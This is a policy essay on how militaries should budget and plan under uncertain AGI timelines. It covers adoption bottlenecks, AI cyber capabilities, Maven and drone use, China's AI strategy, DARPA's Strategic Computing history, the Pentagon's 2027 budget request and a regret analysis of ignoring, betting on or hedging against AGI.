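The same reasoning applies to people and buildings. An officer who joins in 2027 and serves for thirty years retires in 2057, so even under the late distribution there is about a 50% chance that AGI arrives during her career. If she spends her first ten years learning to do analysis that is later automated, the army can't easily give her ten years of experience in something else, a problem it doesn't have with a contractor hired for two years.

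A computing site involves both kinds of decision. Its owner may replace the chips every few years, much as a navy replaces drones, but the building, its power supply and its distance from enemy missiles are harder to change. The ministry can wait to choose the chips until it knows which models it wants to run, though it has to decide much earlier how much electricity the site might need.

The assumption about AGI can matter little even for something that lasts a long time. A runway lasts for decades whatever happens with AI, but the base's housing is more sensitive to the assumption, because a force of uncrewed aircraft might need fewer or different people nearby.

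AGI could also shorten lead times. Sean Lavelle, the Navy engineer who wrote for the Modern War Institute, thinks military innovation could take weeks instead of decades if governments first build the factories and test ranges he recommends. Even then, AGI in 2031 would come four years after the navy had chosen the ship's hull.

### Whether such uncertain forecasts can inform a budget

A finance official could object that these forecasts are useless for budgeting. The chance of AGI before the ship's delivery is 17 percent on one forecast and 75 percent on another. One well-known group moved its predicted dates by years in both directions within twelve months, and a shipyard cannot redesign a hull every quarter to keep up with such changes.

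Defence budgets already depend on forecasts as uncertain as those for AGI. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. From 1928 the ten years began again each day, which made the forecast very hard to prove wrong. The government used the assumption to restrain spending and abandoned it in 1932, seven years before the Second World War. A ministry makes a similar mistake if it always assumes that AGI will arrive just after its planning period ends.

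Military planners don't know whether China will attack Taiwan or how large the Chinese navy will be in 2045, yet they buy ships with both questions in mind. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat short AGI timelines the same way. They point out that planners may debate the odds of a contingency but don't wait for agreement before preparing for it.

The comparison is limited because AGI has no precedent, while analysts can count the hulls in Chinese shipyards and study how earlier powers armed themselves. Sarma and colleagues themselves call the methods for forecasting AGI immature. They recommend watching for signs that long timelines should be reconsidered, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

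An uncertain forecast can still be enough to make a decision if the probability is clearly above or below the relevant threshold. Suppose larger generators and more cooling would add $60 million to the ship's price now, but would cost $300 million to add later if AGI made them necessary. Ignoring interest, the navy should pay now if the chance of needing them is above 20 percent. Even the late distribution, with twenty years allowed for adoption, gives 35 percent. So if a rival navy's use of AGI would indeed make the extra power necessary, the navy can order the generators without deciding which forecast is right.

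Halving the number of bunks is much riskier. The navy would need software that could replace half the crew by 2037. Even if AGI had a 75 percent chance of arriving by then, there would be at least a 25 percent chance that the ship wouldn't have room for the people needed to run it.

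## Whether advantage comes from the best models or from wider use

Even if planners agreed on when AGI would arrive, they would still disagree about what a country gains by having it first. If a stronger model made an army stronger within weeks, a rival's AGI would be an emergency. If the army first needed ten years to connect the model to its sensors, units and weapons, its rivals would have time to respond, and a country with the second-best model might benefit more than the leader. Horowitz and Kahn rely on this second possibility when they call for prioritizing adoption over AGI. Jim Mitre, who wants governments to plan for AGI, also expects adoption to matter more than being first.

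### From a model to a destroyed target

A model's output has a military effect only if other things are in place, as the earlier example of missile launchers hidden among decoys shows. Satellites and drones have to photograph the right area, and engineers need older photographs to test the model on. A network has to deliver the pictures despite enemy jamming. Trained people must judge whether the model is right. The army's rules and doctrine (its agreed way of fighting) must settle who may order a strike. A unit also needs a weapon within range and ammunition for it.

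The table gives invented figures for how many launchers an army could handle each day at each step.

| Step | Launchers a day now | With a far better model |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and drones photograph them | 200 | 200 |
| The network delivers the photographs in time | 120 | 120 |
| Analysts or software identify them | 30 | 3,000 |
| Officers check and approve the strikes | 80 | 80 |
| Units have missiles to fire | 50 | 50 |

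The army now strikes 30 launchers a day, because identification is its slowest step. A model that identifies launchers a hundred times as fast raises the daily total to 50, and an even better one adds nothing until the army has more missiles. If the factory makes five missiles a day, the daily total falls to five once the stock runs out. Running out of missiles is a realistic worry, since in June 2025 American forces reportedly fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors in twelve days, more than the Pentagon had bought in any recent year.

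An army with plenty of missiles but very few analysts would gain much more from the same model. A more capable model could also help with other steps, such as choosing which photographs are worth sending over a jammed network, but it can't supply missiles to an army that has run out.

The national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared AI to a feast and said that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." Adoption is slow partly because people have to work out what to do with the technology. Pruet and colleagues point out that factory owners first used electricity just to replace their central source of mechanical power. The larger gains came later, when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory.

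### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks skip much of this sequence because the weapon is software, which needs no manufacturing, costs almost nothing to copy, and reaches its target over a network. A better model should therefore give power quickly in cyberattacks, if it does so anywhere.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cyber operations at the time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that the company limited access to a few large technology companies through its Project Glasswing programme. The aim was to let them repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

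Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tracked such abilities since 2023, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

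The most careful outside review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI distinguished between finding a software flaw and developing a way to exploit it, since an attacker needs both. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90 percent interval is wide, from three to thirteen months, but even three months is a real advance.

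The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked.

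According to Epoch AI, the spending makes the model harder to judge, but it also matters for the dispute about adoption. If money and access produced most of the increase, much of the gain even in cyber operations came from wider use of AI rather than from a better model.

In May, early fears about Mythos looked exaggerated to some in the industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). One possible reason, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), is that people still had to direct such models and check their results. But Anthropic had kept Mythos from nearly everyone, so a quiet month is little evidence of what would happen if attackers had it.

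That restriction could not preserve a lead for long. By Uren's account in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had concluded by June that powerful offensive abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. In August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Some of these companies sell cyber defences, so they benefit from alarm. But days later OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, and initially limited the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A lead in models seems to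 give an advantage quickly in this domain, but perhaps only for a few months.

### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

A few months can still be long enough to do harm if the defender needs years to respond. AI's recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, show how large the difference between those times can be.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic and OpenAI announced more serious findings on 5 December. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They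 said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use. The agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Because neither government has named the algorithms, outsiders cannot judge how much a hostile military could gain from the weaknesses.

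The response shows how slowly defenders move. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), an executive order earlier in the year moved the deadline for replacing the federal government's vulnerable encryption from 2035 to 2030. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive systems to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do with equipment that nobody can update. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. The government has far more old equipment, and its deadline is about three years later. If a radio's encryption is built into a chip, replacing it may require a technician and a new part, and an enemy can record the radio's messages today in the hope of reading them later.

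The move to the new standards may not be the last. That same week, Anthropic published a separate finding that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. The finding poses no practical danger now, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto reports that officials stressed the ability to replace encryption as much as its strength. A military may therefore gain more from knowing where it uses each algorithm and being able to change it quickly than from picking today's best one.

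An attacker also has to be ready to exploit the effect of a cyberattack. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces relied on. Ukraine found other ways to communicate, including Starlink terminals that began arriving within days, and Russia's ground forces failed to take Kyiv. With a stronger model, the hackers might have disabled more modems, but the Russian columns outside Kyiv would still have lacked fuel and good plans.

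### Maven and the war with Iran

Physical combat depends much more on the later steps. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. They used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and put together strike packages (the aircraft and weapons for a raid), according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The tools included Claude, which they used through the Maven platform.

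The number of targets doesn't show how much AI contributed. The United States has not published an estimate of how many targets its forces would have struck without AI, and those forces already had the aircraft, tankers and missiles to carry out the strikes.

Maven's history is more informative about delay. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. From 2020, soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked alongside engineers to develop the software through regular exercises. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported the corps's own estimate that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that is right, the gain is enormous, but it followed several years of work.

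The general-purpose model came much later and spread faster. Palantir, which builds Maven, began offering Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, and US forces were using it in a major war less than a year and a half later. By then Maven already had its data feeds, security approvals and trained users. Much of the integration work therefore seems to be done for the first system. Later models can use the same connections, so a military that has done this work can benefit from a better model far sooner than one that has not.

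NATO also moved quickly to obtain Maven, saying in 2025 that it had bought a version within six months of setting out what it needed. Vincent reports that use and investment in the US military surged in 2026 after Pentagon leaders ordered Maven's conversion into a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. But the software still needs people to run it, and an anonymous source told her that the programme's director had left that post and that several senior jobs in the office were empty.

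GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, reached its two million weekly users even faster, because a clerk or pilot needs only a browser and an account. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said that the Pentagon historically under-deployed AI. The portal is part of his response, along with plans to put commercial models such as Grok on classified networks. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes those plans. Learning whether the portal helps units fight better would require an exercise pitting units that have it against units that don't.

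### Drones in Ukraine and targets in Gaza

Better software can sometimes make up for a shortage of munitions. In Ukraine, simple AI guides some small drones over the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. To get 1,000 hits, an army needs about 6,700 drones at a 15 percent hit rate but about 1,300 at 75 percent, so the software has the same effect as building five times as many drones. But this is narrow AI on a cheap chip, and the army still has to build the 1,300 drones.

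When software speeds up only one step, a military may rush the next, as reportedly happened in Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each one before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. If the report is right, the army sped up approvals by checking less, which it could do immediately but at a terrible risk to civilians. A claim that AI has made a force faster is therefore incomplete unless it also covers how the force's errors changed.

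### Whether AI will bring a revolution in military affairs

In the 1980s Soviet theorists feared that American sensors and precision weapons would cancel their advantage in troop numbers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall and his colleagues developed this fear into the idea of a revolution in military affairs, drawing on earlier cases such as blitzkrieg and nuclear weapons. Those two cases have different implications for whether an advantage from AGI would come from having the best models or from how militaries use them. A single atomic bomb could destroy a city as soon as an aircraft could carry it. Germany, by contrast, defeated France in 1940 with fewer tanks than its opponents, largely because it had put radios in its tanks and trained the crews to advance quickly with air support.

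In RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine much the same contests as Mitre, such as quantity against quality, and add one between cyber offence and defence. Their preliminary assessment suggests that the US military may have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates before it can exploit AI's potential.

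One of their examples, described in ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, sets 300 excellent autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. In the underlying model, which dates from the First World War, a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the *square* of its numbers. If each fighter destroys enemies nine times as fast as a drone does, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so they win with about 300 left.

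Numbers matter so much here because the model assumes that every aircraft can keep attacking and that several can attack one enemy at once. If the aircraft instead fight one-on-one, strength is quality multiplied by numbers, not by numbers squared. The fighters then score 2,700 against the drones' 950 and win easily. The drones' victory therefore depends on manufacturing 950 of them and on software that lets hundreds coordinate under fire, where better AI could help greatly. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think that large numbers of cheap, adaptable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces.

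So far AI looks more like the radios than the bomb, because the cases from Iran and Ukraine involve better use of existing forces.

### China's bet

Some people who favour adoption say that China has already chosen it over AGI. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan that set targets for smart devices, AI agents and similar products to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The targets cover six areas, which include science, industry and government but not defence.

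The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), calls its own AI programme "intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study by RAND researchers, reviews more than 100 articles that PLA-affiliated journals published from January 2024 to July 2025. The articles concentrate on using AI to speed up the steps from finding a target to striking it, and on supply, transport and maintenance. These are essentially the same steps that limit every other army.

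China's military purchases also suggest a focus on wider use of AI. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET analysed 343 Chinese military AI contracts, most of them for practical systems such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predictive maintenance. Cole McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, later studied 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many civilian companies and universities among the suppliers.

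The PLA is having trouble adopting AI. Its researchers complain of too little real-world data, particularly on air combat and underwater operations, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. They also worry that commanders know too little about AI. The PLA already called its officers' weaknesses the "five incapables", which include judging a situation, understanding superiors' intentions and handling surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA turns to advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. If it does, it may want something close to AGI because it struggles to train good staff officers.

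State-backed institutes in China openly pursue AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, names two in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence works on fundamental research and trains talent, while the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. The think tank was arguing for an American AGI programme, so it had a reason to stress Chinese ambition, but the institutes state this aim themselves. Leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have also named AGI as a goal. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI.

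China has less computing power than the United States. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison covers only two sites, not each country's total capacity, and leaves out any secret facilities and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

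China has set adoption targets, its military buys practical AI, and some of its institutes and companies seek AGI, but one of its biggest data centres is far smaller than the leading American one. Its leaders' priorities have to be inferred from these facts. They may emphasise adoption because they doubt AGI, or because export controls on chips leave them too little computing power to race for it. They may also want both adoption and AGI, like the United States, which gives chatbots to clerks while its companies spend heavily on AGI.

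Public military records cannot settle whether China is interested in AGI. Contract notices omit secret projects, no army can order AGI from a supplier yet, and Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not match what the PLA actually does. A letter from Senator Jim Banks's office asked how Chinese officials and scientists think about AGI, but no public answer has appeared. Until there is one, a planner who assumes that China has no interest in AGI is guessing at its leaders' motives.

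### How long integration takes

The delay varies so much between domains that a single estimate for the whole military would be misleading. These rough estimates assume that a much better model is already available.

| Domain | Delay before a large effect | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Weeks to months | Access to the target, and skilled operators to check the results |
| Cyber defence | Days for a web server, years for encryption built into equipment | Finding and replacing old systems |
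| Headquarters work | A year or two with a working platform, much longer without one | Data, security approval and commanders' trust |
| Drones | Months for new software, 18 months or more for a new fleet | Factories, testing and training |
| Ships, aircraft and undersea sensors | Ten years or more | Design, testing and construction |

AGI could take over some of this work, but it would help least where people have to give approval or a shipyard has to cut steel. A ministry that expects slow adoption can reasonably leave AGI out of many hardware decisions, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to its computer networks.

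Most work on adoption also prepares a force to use AGI. Clean data, secure networks and officers used to questioning a model's answers will be useful with any model, as Maven's quick uptake of Claude suggests. The work is less useful when it ties a unit to one product. If a headquarters spends three years building its procedures around one chatbot's mistakes, it may have to start again when the next model makes different ones. A ministry could test how much a headquarters depends on one model by replacing it during an exercise and timing how long the staff takes to recover.

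Adoption is much worse preparation for an enemy's AGI. Each connection between a model and sensors or weapons also gives an attacker another way in, which is why PLA researchers worry about hidden backdoors in their own AI. For the missile launchers, the two kinds of preparation conflict. Connecting their command network to the best model would speed up their orders, but isolating the network would protect them from the fastest kind of attack that AGI could make possible.

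## Where the money goes, and what a wrong bet would cost

Opponents of planning on AGI say it wastes money on a technology that may come late, while supporters say the money is wasted on forces that AGI will make useless. Nobody has measured either kind of waste, but the United States once ran a large military programme to build intelligent machines, and historians have traced how it spent the money.

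### The Strategic Computing Initiative

From 1983 to 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, spent about $1 billion trying to build computers that could see, understand speech and reason. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped paying for, describes this program, the Strategic Computing Initiative.

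Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software together, then find out what they made possible. His superior, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for products it could picture. So the plan sent to Congress promised three products, one for each of the main military services.

| Product | What DARPA promised in 1983 | What it delivered |
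|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (army) | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | In 1987 it averaged 14 km/h on a test road and steered around plastic bins. DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate (air force) | Help a pilot with navigation, tactics and mission planning during flight | It worked in simulation but never entered service |
| Battle management (navy) | Judge enemy forces, propose strikes, simulate them and explain the results | By 1987 one part did in 90 minutes what took the fleet's staff 15 hours |

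Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac all interfered with the land vehicle's vision system, and its engineers found that they needed different programs for different kinds of road. They also had to pass a public demonstration about once a year, so they chose safe, existing techniques over newer ones that might fail in front of the press. The army showed little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white.

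The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits it with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving, but it fell short of the scout DARPA had promised the army.

In a March 1988 demonstration, the Pilot's Associate needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Its planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers by about 1990. The air force was enthusiastic and the contractors paid half the development costs, but the project ended without reaching a cockpit.

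The navy's system did best. Officers at Pearl Harbor used early versions in their own headquarters and told the developers what to change. The part that saved so much time tracked which ships were ready for which assignments, a much narrower job than planning a battle.

### Why DARPA moved the money

Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 hit the programme hard. Then Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, decided that AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and that more money would not produce them. He said that however many galley slaves you use, "you are not going to row to the moon." The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

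Schwartz favoured parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. These were improving quickly, and making them faster gradually became a goal in itself. By the early 1990s DARPA had shifted its effort from machine intelligence to high-performance computing. Strategic Computing ended in June 1993, and Congress never asked what had happened to the goal of building intelligent machines.

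DARPA bet on the wrong methods as well as too early a date. It put much of its AI money into expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, and largely discounted neural networks, the technique behind today's general-purpose models. A ministry could also fund the wrong methods even if it predicted the date of AGI correctly.

### What DART repaid

The best-known product of Strategic Computing, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was a late addition. It helped staff plan how to move an army, including which ships and aircraft to use, how to load them and where delays would occur. Planners had done most of this by hand, which could take weeks, and DART was meant to cut that to hours. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American planners used it to help move an army corps from Germany to the Gulf.

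According to a 1994 US Commerce Department report cited in Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996), this one use of DART had repaid all the government's investment in AI over 30 years. Roland and Shiman report a smaller claim, that DART justified what Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Neither source shows the calculation, which would require estimating how long the move would have taken without DART and what the delay would have cost. Tate also had reason to repeat a flattering figure, because he was introducing a volume of research from the community that had produced DART.

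The rest of the Gulf War's logistics went less smoothly. Route Fifty's *Problems in first Gulf War spurred new system* (2003) reports that much of the equipment never reached the units it was meant for, and that thousands of containers sat at ports under newer arrivals. DART planned the movement but did not track containers, so these problems don't show that it failed. But they make me doubt that better planning software saved as much as the Commerce Department thought. DART probably repaid a good part of its own cost and some of the programme's, but I would not estimate how much.

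People can draw opposite lessons from this history. A sceptic can say that DARPA spent ten years pursuing general machine intelligence and got a shipping planner and a ship-readiness tool, which it could have ordered directly for far less. A supporter can answer that nobody would have given DARPA $1 billion for a shipping planner, and that the money raised for the larger goal paid for the researchers and computers behind the useful tools. The speech recognition work also met or exceeded its goals.

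Roland and Shiman take the middle view that the programme spent its money at least as well as most government research, but produced good components and not a complete working system. The tools that succeeded had a specific use and a customer who wanted them. This seems to me the most useful lesson for a ministry, because it applies whether the money is labelled "AGI" or "adoption".

### What the Pentagon is asking to buy

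Horowitz and Kahn fear that AGI will divert money, which should be possible to check in the Pentagon's current plans. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memo, issued on 9 January, never mentions AGI. It orders seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for planning battles, simulation, and chatbots for three million staff. It also promises "substantial resources" for computing but gives no amounts, and it refers to a classified annex.

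The budget requests contain the amounts. The fiscal year 2027 request totals $1.5 trillion, and the table separates its AI-related spending by purpose.

| Purpose | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion requested | About $54 billion |
| General-purpose models | Contracts with four companies, worth up to $200 million each | No separate total |
| Computing | No total in the memo | Most of a $46 billion, multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal" |
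| Anything labelled AGI | None found | None found |

The Pentagon's new budget request raises spending on autonomous systems roughly fourfold, from $13.4 billion in the previous year's request to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports the $54.6 billion as funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million, which is about 240 times as much. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new request brings all spending on uncrewed systems under one heading, including training and maintenance. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the drone money is going into existing systems and technologies, so the request clearly prioritizes AI that works today.

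The computing money is harder to classify. MeriTalk reports that AI and joint command and control would receive $58.5 billion, of which the "arsenal" accounts for $46 billion, or 79 percent. An unofficial budget dashboard, *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, gives the same percentage and describes it as computing. The Pentagon is paying for adoption if it uses the computers to run commercial models for its units, but it is pursuing AGI under another name if it uses them to train its own frontier model. The intended use is unclear from the label, and the same building could serve both purposes.

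Much of this money may never arrive. The request depends on $350 billion from reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget laws, according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of the autonomous warfare group's funding would come this way. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects that one-time money cannot support steady production, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier reconciliation fund almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee's priorities for extra money include munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding, but not AI in general.

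The diversion of money from drones or maintenance software to AGI is still a prediction. No public budget line shows it happening, and the committee that Congress created to study AGI has no budget. The place to look for it is the computing request, where a legislator could ask what share of the computers will train new models and what share will run existing ones.

### Money the ministry does not control

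Private companies now pay for most of the effort to build AGI. The Pentagon's four AI model contracts are worth at most $800 million combined, less than 1 percent of the $100 billion or more that Pruet and colleagues estimated for private investment in 2024. Cancelling or doubling the contracts would do little to change the pace of AGI development.

This is a large change from 1983, when DARPA could shape the whole field. If a research approach fails now, investors bear most of the loss. The memo's plan explicitly depends on the "hundreds of billions" that companies are investing. The ministry's main risk has shifted from funding research that fails to buying the wrong equipment and training the wrong people.

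It also carries a risk that DARPA did not. If investors lose patience, the companies may raise prices, stop improving their models or drop military customers, and the ministry cannot make up a shortfall of that size. Smaller countries face the same risk and have less influence over the companies.

### Two ways to buy the wrong things

A ministry can buy too many chips if it expects AGI too early. Suppose it builds a computing site in 2028 because it expects AGI in 2030. The chips cost $6 billion and last five years. If AGI arrives in 2045, the ministry will have bought four sets of chips for $24 billion, and only the last will run AGI. The first three sets can run ordinary models in the meantime, so the ministry wastes only what it spent on chips beyond what those models needed.

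Staff cuts are harder to reverse than chip orders, so a ministry that bets on AGI mainly by adding computers will recover from a mistake much faster than one that bets by closing schools.

The opposite error is to buy platforms or narrow systems that AGI makes obsolete. Strategic Computing offers a small example. DARPA bought researchers LISP machines, computers designed around one programming language for AI, just as the field was moving to general-purpose workstations. In 1983 it also approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to develop a compact version. The specialised machines were a sensible choice for the software of their day, but cheaper general-purpose ones overtook them. In the 1990s one of Carnegie Mellon's self-driving test cars ran on an ordinary notebook computer.

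Today's drone purchases may be less risky than their cost suggests. One official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon now thinks of innovation "in terms of weeks" and typically would not buy a large lot of one item. If it keeps to small lots, the Pentagon would lose only one batch of any design that AGI made useless. A fifteen-year contract for a narrow system, or a ship with no spare electrical power, puts far more at risk.

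If a military buys for AGI too early, auditors will notice more easily than if it buys too late. An idle data centre is easy to find and still runs up electricity bills, whereas an obsolete force can look excellent until it fights. I suspect this makes officials more afraid of buying too early, whichever mistake is more likely.

### Staff time, suppliers and testing

Some losses from a wrong bet, such as staff time, never appear as a budget line. The push for AI adoption demands far more staff time than planning for AGI does. The January memo gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three AI projects. In the same 30 days, departments had to deliver catalogues of their data, and service chiefs and commanders had to appoint someone to lead AI integration. Hiring plans were due in 60 days, and the seven main projects report monthly. The AGI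 committee's quarterly meeting is a small burden by comparison, although it takes the time of more senior people.

Under the memo, officials will also review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. Taken literally, this could penalise a headquarters for practising with radio and paper, which is a cheap hedge against a hostile AGI.

Depending on a few suppliers can be costly too. In 1993 congressional auditors found that DARPA had not been involved in any major purchase of new machines from rivals of its two favoured makers of parallel computers, Intel and Thinking Machines. A year or so later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy. The memo requires the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Few companies release frontier models, so the rule favours them.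 The memo partly offsets this by requiring modular designs, which let a programme replace one supplier's component with another's. It also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use", which could reduce the choice again if a supplier refuses.

The memo also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." "Alignment" could mean agreement between offices or AI that does what people intend. The second reading is more worrying, but on either one a programme manager would learn that delay is the worse mistake. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) sets these demands beside the binding requirements in the 2026 defence act, which managers must meet at the same time.

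By encouraging a race to adopt AI, the memo creates the same pressure to skip safety checks that critics fear from a race to AGI. A ministry that leaves AGI out of its plans still faces this pressure, so it has to protect testing time separately. For example, it could allow a new model into office work after 30 days but keep it out of targeting until it has passed a fixed set of trials.

### A regret table

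Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. Like Dewar's method, measuring regret does not require planners to agree on the probability of AGI.

Suppose a ministry has three strategies. It can *ignore* AGI and buy only for today's AI. It can *bet* that AGI will arrive by 2030, building large computing sites and cutting staff. Or it can *hedge* by keeping its staff, isolating vital networks, training a repair team and buying systems it can change. The numbers in the table below are invented. They are in billions of dollars and combine spending with the harm a rival's AGI would do to an unprepared force. For brevity, the table leaves out an arrival between 2045 and 2060.

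| Total cost | AGI by 2030 | AGI between 2030 and 2045 | No AGI by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Bet | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Hedge | 50 | 20 | 10 |

Ignoring AGI costs nothing until it arrives, and the harm is smaller if it arrives later because there is more time to respond. The bet prevents the harm but becomes more expensive the longer AGI takes, since the ministry has to replace equipment it bought too soon and rebuild the staff it cut. The hedge costs 10. If AGI comes by 2030, the hedge prevents 60 percent of the harm, leaving 40, for a total of 50. If AGI comes later, the hedge prevents 75 percent, leaving 10, for a total of 20.

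The regret of a choice is its cost minus the lowest cost in the same column. If AGI arrives by 2030, the bet has the lowest cost, 30, so ignoring AGI has a regret of 100 − 30 = 70.

| Regret | AGI by 2030 | AGI between 2030 and 2045 | No AGI by 2060 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 70 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Bet | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Hedge | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A ministry that wants to limit its largest regret should hedge. This is unsurprising, because I assumed that the hedge has a low price and works. Changing the assumptions one at a time is more informative.

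| Assumption changed | Ignore | Bet | Hedge | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 | 20 | Hedge |
| The hedge prevents none of the harm from AGI by 2030 | 70 | 60 | 80 | Bet |
| AGI by 2030 does 300 of harm, not 100 | 270 | 60 | 100 | Bet |
| The bet costs 80 if AGI never comes, not 60 | 70 | 80 | 20 | Hedge |
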